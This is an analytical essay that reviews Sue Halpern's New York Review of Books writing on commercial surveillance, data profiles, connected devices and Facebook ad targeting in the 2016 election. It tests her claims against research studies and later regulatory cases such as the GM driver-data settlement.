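# Sue Halpern on data collection, surveillance and the internet of things

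## The web and connected devices as surveillance, 2013–2014

Sue Halpern is an American journalist and novelist who writes about technology, privacy, the law and many other subjects. She is a scholar in residence at Middlebury College in Vermont, according to *Sue Halpern*, a November 2024 contributor page from The New York Review of Books. *When the Brain Becomes Data*, a 2023 interview by Halpern and Bowen, covers how she began writing for the magazine. Its co-editor Barbara Epstein, the mother of a college friend, told her to write for it rather than take a job there. Her first piece, on disability, came out in 1988, and more than sixty have followed.

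A New York Review essay usually reviews several books together, sometimes with a film. The reviewer judges them but also uses their facts and quotations in her own argument. Halpern told Bowen that she looks for connections between ideas, events and writers. As a result, many numbers in her essays are second-hand, and she seldom explains how anyone arrived at them.

Personal data means any recorded fact about an identifiable person, such as a birth date or a place visited. Each such fact is a data point. A data broker collects personal data from many sources and sells it. A profile is the set of recorded and inferred traits that a company attaches to one person to predict or influence their behaviour. Commercial surveillance is the tracking of people by companies for profit. In the 2010s, Halpern complained that it feeds surveillance by the state.

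### "Are We Puppets in a Wired World?"

The New York Review of Books published this essay in its issue of 7 November 2013, a few months after the first leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Halpern opens with Data to Decisions, a $92 million programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Under it, the navy was testing software meant to predict unrest and terrorist attacks from sources such as blog posts, e-mail, photographs and weather reports. DARPA had also created the network that grew into the internet, and much of the essay is a history of how that network filled up with data worth mining.

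Halpern treats the launch of Google's search engine in 1998 as a turning point. After it, she argues, people's questions became valuable as well as the answers, because someone who looks up Hawaiian atolls may well buy a Hawaiian holiday, and advertisers will pay to reach that person. In the 2000s, Facebook, Twitter and other social sites let people with no technical skill publish their daily lives, and users got into the habit of posting where they shopped and what they had for dinner. Halpern calls the convenience "merely bait", and thinks most users probably knew that their disclosures funded the service and did not especially care.

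This becomes surveillance when separate pieces of data are combined. People give up a single data point without much thought because it is worth little, but joined to others it can reveal something they never told anyone. Halpern gives the example of Target, the American store chain, which had inferred pregnancies from purchases and search terms. In her other example, which is hypothetical, a lender works out an applicant's race from music downloads and magazine subscriptions and refuses the mortgage. Withholding data doesn't help much either, and here Halpern repeats the critic Evgeny Morozov's point that once many people post their weight and blood pressure, an insurer can draw conclusions about a customer who doesn't.

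The Wall Street Journal had found that 50 popular websites placed 3,180 tracking devices on a single test computer, about 64 per site, mostly without the user's knowledge. Halpern also cites an estimate from Eric Siegel's book *Predictive Analytics* that a user's data costs about half a cent to buy, while the average user is worth $1,200 a year to internet advertising. She treats this gap as what drives the whole business. But half a cent buys one copy of data that the seller can sell repeatedly, while $1,200 is a guess at what one person is worth in a year to all advertisers and websites combined. The $1,200 also looks high given the essay's figures for Facebook, which had 850 million members and a value of about $80 billion, or some $94 a member for the entire company. Data was certainly cheap compared with what companies made from it, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

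Halpern argues that people cannot protect themselves with privacy settings or by leaving out their names. She cites Stanford researchers who found that half of internet advertising companies kept tracking people who had switched tracking controls on. She also cites an experiment in which the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified unnamed people, with a success rate of 84 to 97 percent. Halpern says the subjects were in the Human Genome Project, but they were in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers put their DNA and medical histories online without their names.

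Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, began with all 1,130 profiles that were public in September 2011. Of these, 579 gave a full date of birth, a gender and a five-digit postal code. The team searched for the same three facts in voter records bought from a data broker and on a public-records website, and counted a match only when it led to a single name. They also wrote programs to search volunteers' uploaded files, some of which had the volunteer's name in the file name. In total, they found 241 names. The project's staff checked the list and found that 84 percent of the names were correct, or up to 97 percent if nicknames such as Jim for James are counted.

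The team correctly named between 202 and 234 people, or 35 to 40 percent of the profiles with full demographic details and 18 to 21 percent of all profiles. A reader of Halpern's essay could easily infer a rate nearly five times too high. Her summary also suggests that medicines and medical procedures helped the team find the names, when naming people was what exposed those details. Nearly a third of the names came only from the uploaded files, which shows carelessness more than the power of combined data.

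The experiment is still bad news for anonymity. A better-equipped searcher would have identified more people, because the voter records covered only about 72 percent of voters and some people had moved between the date of their profiles and that of the newer public records. Even one in five is a high risk for somebody whose profile mentions an abortion or a history of sexual abuse. However, the project had never promised its volunteers privacy, and Sweeney and colleagues suggest an easy fix, which is to give only a year of birth or a less precise postal code. Halpern's claim that anonymity offers "little or no shield" is about right for a person who publishes all three facts, but too strong for everyone else.

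The last part of Halpern's essay covers how the data is used. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn data into a result such as a score, a ranking or a prediction. Halpern reports that police departments were using such predictions to decide where to patrol, and that half of the American states used some kind of predictive analysis in parole decisions. She concedes that machines may generally decide more accurately than people. But she worries about prisoners who would never have offended again, whatever the algorithm predicted, and who have almost no way to contest the prediction. Algorithms also carry the biases of the people who write them, and companies skew some of them on purpose. Halpern calls their reductiveness the real bias, because they make sense of a complicated world by leaving out whatever nobody has measured, which is most of it. Software that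 looks for hit songs, for example, looks for the riffs of earlier hits. Amazon dropped its human editors when its recommendation algorithm proved better at selling books.

Reductiveness alone is a weak objection to an algorithm, since maps and medical charts are reductive too. The objection is serious when the person affected cannot restore what the algorithm left out, as in the parole case. Halpern's complaint about songs and books is different, because there she objects to a culture that pays only for what has already succeeded.

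Halpern's example of data analysis done well is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search engine. She calls it "very accurate", but it had made large errors before she wrote. By February 2013, nine months before the essay, it was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. It had also missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), which compared ten years of its estimates with official surveillance, came out three weeks before the date of Halpern's issue.

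The reasons Google's flu estimates failed would have supported Halpern's argument better than their supposed success did. Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 official data points, and with so many candidates some were bound to fit by chance. Several followed winter rather than flu, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball. Google then began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses to its users, which probably altered the behaviour it claimed to measure by prompting more flu searches, whether or not more people were ill.

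Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think its bad reputation is mostly undeserved. They compared its estimates with the incomplete figures that health officials have during the week itself, instead of the final figures that arrive later. Excluding the disastrous 2012–13 season, its mean squared error was about two and a half times that of the early official figures. Once they corrected Google's estimates with recent official data, the error fell by 44 percent overall, to below that of the official figures. Flu Trends was therefore useful as a supplement to official data, but Halpern was wrong to call it "very accurate", and the evidence against that description had already been published when she wrote.

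### "The Creepy New Wave of the Internet"

A year later, in The New York Review of Books of 20 November 2014, Halpern turned to the internet of things: everyday objects with sensors and an internet connection, such as thermostats, cars and fitness bands. Her own thermostat at home could text her if the temperature fell below 45 degrees Fahrenheit.

Halpern argues that few people had noticed anything important going on because the products look silly. One company sold an alarm clock that gave off the smell of bacon. Another sold a tray that told its owner, anywhere in the world, how many eggs were in the refrigerator. British Airways gave transatlantic passengers blankets with sensors that glowed red for stress and blue for calm, and learned that people are happiest when eating and most relaxed when asleep. But each of these objects sends a record of somebody's behaviour to a company. Halpern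 quotes the technology site Gigaom on the business case: "It's about cheap data." Google had already written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about how it might run advertisements on home appliances.

Halpern's best idea in the essay is that people can edit what they show on social media but not what connected devices record about them. Facebook users post the holiday pictures and leave out the quarrel, so even heavy users keep a good deal back, and Halpern describes social media as opacity that passes for transparency. A connected toothbrush or television records what its owner does, and the owner can change the record only by behaving differently. In 2013 she had written repeatedly of what people "choose" to use and carry, but in this essay she expected the chances to opt out to dwindle as ordinary objects went online.

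She then considers who else might use the data these devices collect. Cars already had seat sensors that counted passengers and an event data recorder, like an aircraft's black box. Robert Scoble and Shel Israel, whose book *Age of Context* she was reviewing, reported a general legal consensus that police would be able to subpoena car logs as they do phone records. A doorbell that announces which family member is on the way home could supply evidence in court. Fitness bands could send heart rates and sleep patterns to an insurer or an employer, and a kitchen wall that displays the family's moods could lead to advertisements for antidepressants. The sensors existed, but most of these uses of their data were conjecture, as Halpern more or less admits when she writes that it takes "very little imagination" to foresee them.

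Hackers were the other danger, because each connected object is a small computer on a network and gives them another way in. Hewlett-Packard had examined ten popular devices and found 250 security flaws. Researchers had built a $20 tool that could take over a car's steering, brakes and locks. Halpern thought attacks on single homes and cars were frightening but limited in scope, and she worried more about attacks on factories and the electricity grid. The Department of Homeland Security had responded to 256 cyberattacks in the previous year, half of them aimed at the grid.

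One of Halpern's examples does not hold up. She writes that criminals broke into more than 100,000 internet-enabled appliances, including refrigerators, and sent 750,000 spam e-mails. The security company Proofpoint made this claim in January 2014. Within days, its competitor Symantec replied that it had traced the spam to ordinary Windows computers infected with well-known malicious software. Devices in one home usually share a single internet address, so an outsider who traces a message to that address may find a refrigerator there and wrongly identify it as the source of spam sent from a laptop. Halpern, writing ten months later, does not mention the dispute. The Hewlett-Packard count does not depend on Proofpoint's claim and is better evidence that the devices were insecure.

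Halpern describes her opponents' views at length. The most ambitious are those of Jeremy Rifkin, a writer and business consultant, in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*. Rifkin expects sensors on everything to feed a continuous stream of data to algorithms, which will cut waste until one more unit of almost any good costs close to nothing to make. He predicts that production will no longer need much labour, capitalism will decline, and people will share goods and property on what he calls the collaborative commons. He doesn't consider the loss of privacy serious, because he regards privacy as a habit of the capitalist era, which began when people withdrew behind locked doors. Before that, they bathed, ate and slept in company.

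David Rose, an MIT instructor whose company puts internet connections into umbrellas and medicine vials, makes a gentler case in *Enchanted Objects*. He looks forward to glasses that show strangers' names above their heads at a party. He also invented the mood wall, which he hopes will help families understand one another's hidden feelings. Scoble and Israel argue that the more the technology knows about people, the more it can do for them. They concede that this can feel chilling but judge it worthwhile in the vast majority of cases.

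Halpern disputes Rifkin's claim that the young have lost interest in privacy, saying he confuses sharing with openness. She also points to Ello, a new social network that promised not to collect or sell its users' data and was receiving up to 31,000 requests an hour for invitations. A rush of sign-ups is weak evidence that people care deeply about privacy, however. She leaves Rifkin's history unchallenged, though she could have answered it with her own observation, elsewhere in the essay, that the data lies "largely out of reach of the individual" but within reach of anyone willing to pay. Rifkin's villagers who bathed together could all see each other, whereas the owner of a connected thermostat cannot see the company that collects its data. Halpern does not deny the benefits that Scoble and Israel describe, but she objects that people hand over the data unwittingly or without asking what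 they get for it.

Halpern is more scathing about Rifkin's view of work. He held up Etsy, the online craft market with 900,000 small producers, as a model of the new economy. Halpern counters with a Slate report that 65 percent of the Etsy sellers who had made less than $100 in the past year still called their shop a business. She argues that much of the new sharing was happening because steady jobs were disappearing, a theme she returns to in her later writing on automation.

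Halpern trusted promoters too much about how quickly connected devices would spread. She repeats a forecast that they would grow from 12.5 billion in 2010 to 25 billion in 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. According to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), there were 18.5 billion in 2024, and the total will pass 50 billion only by 2035, fifteen years late. Her figures included mobile phones and the newer ones do not, but adding several billion phones does not close the gap. IoT Analytics, the research firm behind the newer count, puts the total at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025 and classes 45 percent of the connections as business ones. Halpern had expected businesses to drive the growth, with home gadgets as the showcase, but consumer devices account for more of the connections. Even a single connected car, however, is enough to support her argument about surveillance.

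### The General Motors case

Halpern wrote in 2014 that a car that can remind its driver to stop for dessert belongs to a system that identifies the driver and tracks where the driver has been and with whom. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, brought its first action over data from connected cars, against General Motors (GM) and its OnStar service. OnStar offered emergency help and traffic information, and an extra feature called Smart Driver was supposed to help people improve their driving. The agency alleged that the sign-up process was so confusing that some customers did not know they had Smart Driver. GM recorded their hard braking, speeding and late-night trips, and for some of them recorded the car's location every three seconds.

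GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for lenders and insurers. Insurers used the files to set rates and refuse coverage. One customer told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

The states went further. On 29 October, the Oregon Department of Justice announced that GM would pay $220 million to settle a case brought by 36 attorneys general (*Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, 2026). According to Smalley's *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (2026), the states alleged that insurers could see how many trips a person made and when each began and ended. They also alleged that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling buyers and that GM ranked the dealers against one another. GM allegedly told more than 370,000 customers, wrongly, that it was not monitoring them,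 then quietly removed them from the programme, while brokers and insurers kept the data they already had.

GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney, and Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. That is roughly two dollars per driver for records that could raise the same driver's insurance bill. This example of cheap data with expensive consequences is better documented than the half-cent and the $1,200.

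GM settled, so no court has tested these allegations at trial, and the effect on premiums varied by state. California forbids insurers to price by driving behaviour, as the legal news site Mondaq notes, so drivers there avoided the increases. The state still obtained a $12.75 million settlement over the sale of location and other data from hundreds of thousands of Californians. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes this as the largest penalty yet under the state's privacy law.

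Halpern correctly described, a decade early, how a feature sold as a convenience could create a record that drivers could not edit and that went to buyers they had never heard of. Her passage on cars was about the police, however, while the GM case concerns insurers, whom she had mentioned in connection with fitness bands. Her forecast that privacy "will disappear" was too fatalistic, at least as a matter of law. In a final order in January 2026, the FTC barred GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For twenty years, GM must also get express consent before collecting data from its cars, with some exceptions, and must let customers obtain and delete the data it holds. But GM's Smart Driver program had run since 2016, and the company shut it down only after The New York Times exposed the data sales in 2024. Texas has a separate suit still open,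 in which it seeks a jury trial and the deletion of the data.

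## Data profiles, their errors and their uses in "They Have, Right Now, Another You"

GM's records of its drivers mostly described things they had done. In "They Have, Right Now, Another You", which The New York Review of Books published on 22 December 2016, Halpern turned to the traits that companies infer from such records, and reported that many of the inferences about her were wrong. She was reviewing two books. *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is about algorithms that score people for jobs, loans and prison sentences. *Virtual Competition*, by the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, is about markets in which algorithms set prices.

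### How Facebook assembled a profile

Halpern starts with a Washington Post report that Facebook collects 98 data points on each of its nearly two billion users. People volunteered their age, university and relationship status, and revealed more in posts and photographs. Facebook also tracked them on other websites. The Miami Herald's *98 personal data points that Facebook uses to target ads to you*, a reprint of the Post's report, explains that any page with a "Like" or "share" button alerted Facebook when it loaded, even if the visitor had logged off. Data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian added information from loyalty cards, warranties and public records, and their own guesses, such as whether a parent was likely to buy organic food.

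A florist could use all this to reach women from a particular town who had moved away, had a high estimated income and had a mother with a birthday coming up. The town came from the user's profile, the birthday from Facebook's calendar and the income from Acxiom.

The 98 items on the Post's list are ways for an advertiser to choose an audience, and no user would have fitted all of them. They also vary in breadth. Owning a motorcycle is one item, but so is "interests", which covers everything from gummy candy to the Republican Party. Halpern's comparison with Acxiom, which she says had 1,500 data points per person, is therefore weak evidence of which company knew more.

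She also writes that Facebook sells the data points to advertisers, but it mainly sold access to an audience. Advertisers picked categories, and Facebook showed their advertisements to users who fitted them and kept the data itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes this kind of targeting (EFF 2019), and its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, had told the Post that Facebook's business was to amass data and "slowly dole out access to it". A data broker's customer, by contrast, gets a copy of the data. The difference matters for the law, because a ban on selling personal data would hurt brokers badly but leave most of Facebook's business alone. It matters much less to someone who receives a predatory advertisement, since the advertiser can reach that person without knowing their name.

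### Halpern's two tests on herself

Facebook let users look up the interests it had listed for them. Halpern's included farms, money, happiness, flight attendants, gummy candy and the Republican Party. Facebook also listed her as having liked pages about cookie dough, Tyrannosaurus rex, a wrestler known as the Edge and the Japanese duo Puffy AmiYumi. She had liked none of them. The closest she had come was liking the boxer Claressa Shields, whose nickname is T-Rex.

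Halpern wonders whether she was worth more to Facebook as a fan of Puffy AmiYumi, who had tens of thousands of followers, than as a fan of Dugway, a local band with fewer than a thousand, but admits she will never know. The T-Rex entry suggests a more ordinary explanation, that software matched a nickname to the wrong topic. Some entries may not be errors, because a journalist can be interested in the Republican Party without supporting it.

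For the second test, Halpern tried a prediction tool from the Psychometrics Centre at the University of Cambridge, which works from a person's Facebook likes. The tool suggested that she was probably male and slightly more conservative than liberal, although she had expressed affection for Bernie Sanders on Facebook. It also wrongly suggested that she was single, and rated her as more relaxed than 62 percent of the population, which she calls questionable. According to the tool, her likes for The New York Times and the climate group 350.org made her look less interested in politics. The Centre was selling this service to businesses as "instant psychological assessment of your users".

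One person's results are not enough to judge a method's accuracy. A method that is right about gender nine times in ten will still be wrong about many women, and Halpern could be one of them. The Centre's researchers had tested their predictions on tens of thousands of people, but Halpern does not discuss those tests.

### What the Cambridge studies found

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, entering 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 if not. They used singular value decomposition to condense the columns into 100 components, each roughly a pattern of things that the same people tend to like,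 and regression to estimate how strongly each component was associated with a trait such as age or gender. To check the results, they split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with a model trained on the other nine.

| Distinction | Pairs the model told apart |
|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
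| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Parents together or separated before the user turned 21 | 60% |

These percentages are easy to misread. The 93 percent for gender means that if you pick one man and one woman at random, the model will tell which is which 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Labelling one person is harder, especially when the trait is rare. In this sample, the researchers classed 4.3 percent of men as gay. A figure of 88 percent is about what you would expect from a test that identifies 80 percent of gay men and wrongly flags 20 percent of straight men. Among 1,000 men, that test would flag about 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so about 85 percent of the men it flagged would be straight.

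According to the tool's results, six out of ten men with Halpern's likes were gay, and this was about average. These claims cannot both be true of a population like the volunteers, in which about one man in 23 was gay. The tool may have presented a relative score as if it were a share of real people.

Halpern was also much older than the average volunteer, who was about 26, as she had been writing for the magazine for 28 years. Accuracy also depends on how many likes a person has, and she does not say how many she had. The wrong prediction of her relationship status is less surprising, since that was one of the things the model predicted worst.

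Personality is harder to predict than gender. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no higher than 0.30 for the other three "big five" traits. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted personality more accurately in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, a study of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford News (2015).

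A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation in scores, though beating someone's friends is impressive. Results across the field are lower. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, or 8 to 16 percent of the variation. Halpern's phrase "wildly erroneous" is therefore too harsh for the predictions of gender and race, but nearly right for those of temperament.

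### Who decides that a magazine is feminine

Halpern writes that someone at the Centre "decided" that readers of The New York Review are feminine and readers of tech blogs masculine, and she calls this presumption rather than science. She is wrong about the mechanism, which didn't require anyone at the Centre to have an opinion about the magazine. If women in the sample liked its page more often than men did, the regression would give the page a weight towards "female". The same could happen if the magazine's readers also liked other pages popular with women, because the model works with patterns of likes rather than single pages. This may be how a climate group came to count against an interest in politics. Many of the associations have no obvious meaning. For example, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

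But people had made many other decisions. The researchers assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures. They took sexual orientation from Facebook's "Interested in" field and had no category for bisexual people. They chose which traits to predict, and they used volunteers who had wanted to take a personality test on Facebook. Someone also chose to describe a statistical association to the tool's users in words like "feminine".

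A better example from Halpern's essay is an online beauty contest whose organisers used artificial intelligence to judge photographs from around the world. Almost all the women it picked were white. The photographs it had been trained on showed mostly white women, so it favoured light skin even though its programmers had not told it to. That kind of bias is harder to find than a prejudiced rule because it isn't written down anywhere.

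### Proxies, pain points and wrong profiles

In 2013 Halpern objected that algorithms are reductive. She drew a more precise objection from O'Neil's book, about proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know. Some employers use credit scores as a proxy for reliability at work, although someone who misses payments because of an illness can still turn up on time. Others use personality tests, which O'Neil says are poor predictors of job performance. An employer who relied on the Cambridge tool would be using likes to estimate personality and personality to predict good work, with errors at both steps.

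O'Neil also describes advertisers who look for people's "pain point", the place where they suffer most. These advertisers offer payday loans to people with poor credit and expensive courses at for-profit colleges to people in dead-end jobs. Halpern could have connected this practice with Facebook's categories, but does not. The Post's list shows that advertisers could select users who carried a credit card balance, and users who were "receptive" to offers of prepaid debit cards or higher education.

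These two complaints can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Predatory advertising depends on accurate profiles, because a lender could not find desperate people with profiles as bad as Halpern's. But an advertiser doesn't need every profile to be right. It only needs a group with a higher share of likely customers than average, and it loses very little on the people who ignore the advertisement. A mistake does far more harm when someone uses the profile to choose employees or set a prison sentence, and the harm usually falls on the person whose profile is wrong.

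A wrong profile does less harm to privacy than a right one. Facebook learned nothing about Halpern by listing cookie dough. But other people may act on a false profile as if it were true. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a shop that sends vouchers for prenatal vitamins to an unmarried woman whose family would not accept a pregnancy. She may be in danger whether or not she is pregnant. Halpern's own example, from Ezrachi and Stucke, is the centenary website of the black fraternity Omega Psi Phi, which attracted automated advertisements for low-quality credit cards and others suggesting that the visitor had an arrest record.

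David Stillwell, who worked on both Cambridge studies, argues in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why Facebook knows you better than your mum* (2015) that people who hate targeted recommendations often do so because the targeting is not good enough. This reasonably answers the cookie dough example, but not the problem of payday loans, which better targeting would make worse.

### Prices that depend on the customer

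Halpern writes that Amazon, Orbitz and Expedia set prices according to who they think the customer is, and that the rich often pay less. A British retailer was testing electronic price tags that recognised a shopper's phone and changed the price accordingly. Halpern also says that Orbitz customers with Mac computers paid more, but The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2012 that Orbitz was showing them more expensive hotels, not charging them more for the same room.

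American regulators now call the practice surveillance pricing and include this sort of steering in their studies of it. An FTC staff paper (2025), based on documents from six companies, described software that can set prices for a group of stores, sort customers into segments or rearrange their search results. A pharmacy could leave its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway. A shop could infer from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the buyer was a rushed parent who would not object to the price.

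These cases were hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's announcement, saying that retailers "frequently" use personal information to tailor prices. Commissioner Ferguson dissented because the staff had not finished studying the effect on prices. The paper is good evidence that Halpern was right about what the technology could do, but weaker evidence of how much it affected what people paid.

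Hong (2026), in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*, reports that the FTC proposed in August 2026 to warn companies that hiding personalised pricing from customers could violate the ban on unfair or deceptive conduct. The FTC said it could not prohibit personalised prices under its current authority, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026).

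Maryland has gone further for food. Its new law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars delivery services and grocers with at least 15,000 square feet of space from using personalised pricing to charge particular customers more, according to DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026). Consumer Reports, a consumer group, complains that the law has industry-friendly loopholes and weak enforcement.

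A disclosure rule works only if shoppers understand the notice and can go elsewhere. Survey evidence on both points is discouraging.

### Whether people agree to the bargain

Halpern thinks that people give their data away "in drips and drops" without considering what others will do with it. She adds that most, if asked, would call this a small sacrifice for free directions and e-mail. In early 2015, the year before her article, Turow, Hennessy and Draper of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,506 adult internet users by telephone for *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. About 91 percent disagreed that a discount is a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. That wording encourages people to disagree, but 55 percent also objected to a shop building a picture of them to improve its service.

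The researchers counted 58 percent of respondents as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. When interviewers described an imaginary supermarket that offered discounts in exchange for recording all of a customer's purchases, 43 percent accepted the deal. Only 19 percent still accepted when they heard that the supermarket would make assumptions about their race or ethnicity.

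Of the people who took the deal, 57 percent were resigned and 32 percent believed in such trade-offs. Turow and colleagues conclude that resignation is why many people appear to be trading their data for benefits. Their figures don't quite support this, because 58 percent of the whole sample was resigned, so 57 percent is what you would expect if resignation made no difference. They also found no correlation between resignation and taking the deal, though belief in trade-offs did predict who took it. Still, most people who accepted did not endorse the bargain in principle. The survey also found more resignation among people who knew more about marketing practices, which is hard to reconcile with Halpern's idea that people simply don't think.

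For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,014 adults in 2022 and classed 74 percent as resigned. They did the work with an unrestricted grant from Facebook. Changes in method may explain some of the increase since 2015. People then had to agree that they had "come to accept" having little control, but in 2022 they apparently had to agree only that they had "come to believe" it. Most of the later group also answered online rather than by telephone. This time, resignation was a little more common among those who took the supermarket deal, at 81 percent.

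The researchers also gave people a quiz of 17 true-or-false statements about privacy and online commerce, and 77 percent got nine or fewer right. Most did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission. Only 5 percent both passed the quiz and were not resigned. So Halpern was right that people know little about what happens to their data, but she was unfair to most of them in saying they trade it away "mindlessly". Even Eckersley, who called Facebook's targeting methods the most invasive in the world, kept an account because he needed it to stay in touch with friends and family.

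### Government buyers

Halpern ends by arguing that no firewall separates commercial surveillance from government surveillance. Police and intelligence agencies buy from data brokers, she writes, because the data is cheap and rich, and because buying it gets them around laws that limit what they can collect themselves. The legal motive is the most serious, because police who want a warrant have to persuade a judge that they have good reason to search, but they can buy data without doing so.

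She names no source for these purchases, and her examples are of other kinds of surveillance. Yahoo had monitored its users' incoming e-mail for the US government. Police used an app called Geofeedia, which located public posts from about a dozen social networks, to spy on activists and shut down protests. Palantir, which had CIA funding, made software that combined data from traffic cameras, purchases and e-mail exchanges, and could help an officer judge whether a driver with a broken headlight might be a criminal. Companies also had to answer subpoenas. Banning agencies from buying data from brokers would not prevent any of these practices, and agencies could still buy data if the rules for subpoenas were stricter.

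Halpern was right, though, that US intelligence agencies buy commercially available data. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in June 2023, acknowledged that they acquire a large amount of it. Some of it is so sensitive that the agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

She ends by suggesting that consumers' habit of giving away data may threaten freedom more than government overreach does. The two threats are hard to compare if there is no firewall between them, because the agencies are buying the same data that people give to companies.

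## Facebook's advertising tools, elections and privacy law, 2016–2019

Halpern published "Facebook, Twitter & Trump" in The New York Review of Books within days of Donald Trump's election as president. She argued that most explanations of the result overlooked the "outsized influence" of the internet. Facebook showed people what their friends were reading, so they stopped noticing the biases they all shared. Automated accounts (bots) had written one in five of the four million election tweets in a University of Southern California study. By another count, bots made up 39 percent of Trump's Twitter followers and only 5 percent of Hillary Clinton's. These figures don't show whether bots changed anyone's vote. Halpern did not mention political advertising in the article, but by the following summer it was her main explanation for the result.

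### Ordinary tools instead of psychographics

Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups chosen by their data. American campaigns had done it for years. In 2004, George W. Bush's team sorted voters into thirty groups and wrote messages for each. Psychographics sorts people by inferred personality to tailor messages to them. Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that Trump's campaign hired in 2016, claimed to have personality profiles of 220 million Americans. It had paid people a dollar or two to fill in a survey and install an app that also gave the firm access to their friends' Facebook profiles without the friends' knowledge.

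In "How He Used Facebook to Win", which The New York Review of Books published on 8 June 2017, Halpern argued that Facebook was essential to Trump's victory because his campaign made skilful, legal use of tools that Facebook offered to advertisers generally, not because of psychographics. Consultants from both parties had told The New York Times that they doubted Cambridge Analytica's claims. Ted Cruz had used its methods in the Republican primaries and lost. Five weeks after the election, the firm's chief data scientist, Matt Oczkowski, told a panel that "we actually didn't do any psychographics with the Trump campaign" because five months had not been long enough.

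Oczkowski's denial is useful evidence but not disinterested, since the firm had boasted of the opposite shortly before. Evidence from Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who collected the Facebook data, is also useful but not disinterested. In a BBC interview replayed in WNYC's *How Facebook Helped Trump...Without Cambridge Analytica* (2018), Kogan guessed that the predictions were six times more likely to get everything wrong about a person than everything right. This is less damning than it sounds, because getting everything right is a demanding standard. If you guessed at random whether people were high, middle or low on five traits, you would get all five wrong 32 times as often as all five right.

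The weak correlations between Facebook likes and personality are a better reason for doubt. Scientific American, however, describes experiments on more than 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality drew 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more online purchases. Those are relative increases in consumer advertising, where clicks and purchases are rare, and changing someone's vote is much harder than getting them to click on an advertisement.

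Halpern argues against psychographics but does not dispute Cambridge Analytica's importance. By her account, Trump's campaign used the firm's algorithms to rank the states it needed and identify 13.5 million persuadable voters. In the last weeks, the algorithms also determined where he travelled.

### How the campaign used Facebook

Brad Parscale, the Trump campaign's digital director, began by spending $2 million, his whole budget at the time, on Facebook advertisements. He uploaded the names of all known Trump supporters through a tool called Custom Audiences. Antonio García Martínez, who once managed Facebook's ad-targeting business, told WNYC that the advertiser supplies a spreadsheet of names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and Facebook looks for the matching accounts. Parscale could then divide these supporters by race, gender, location and other traits.

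Next he used Lookalike Audiences, which finds other Facebook users who resemble the people on the list. García Martínez thinks this is where Facebook's data is really valuable. People who resemble a campaign's donors are quite likely to share their politics, whereas somebody who likes BMW's page may not intend to buy a BMW.

García Martínez also asked how an advertiser would find neurotic people on Facebook, which offered no such category. But a firm that had already labelled voters as neurotic could upload their names as a Custom Audience. Facebook's ordinary tools could therefore have delivered psychographic targeting, and were not really an alternative to it.

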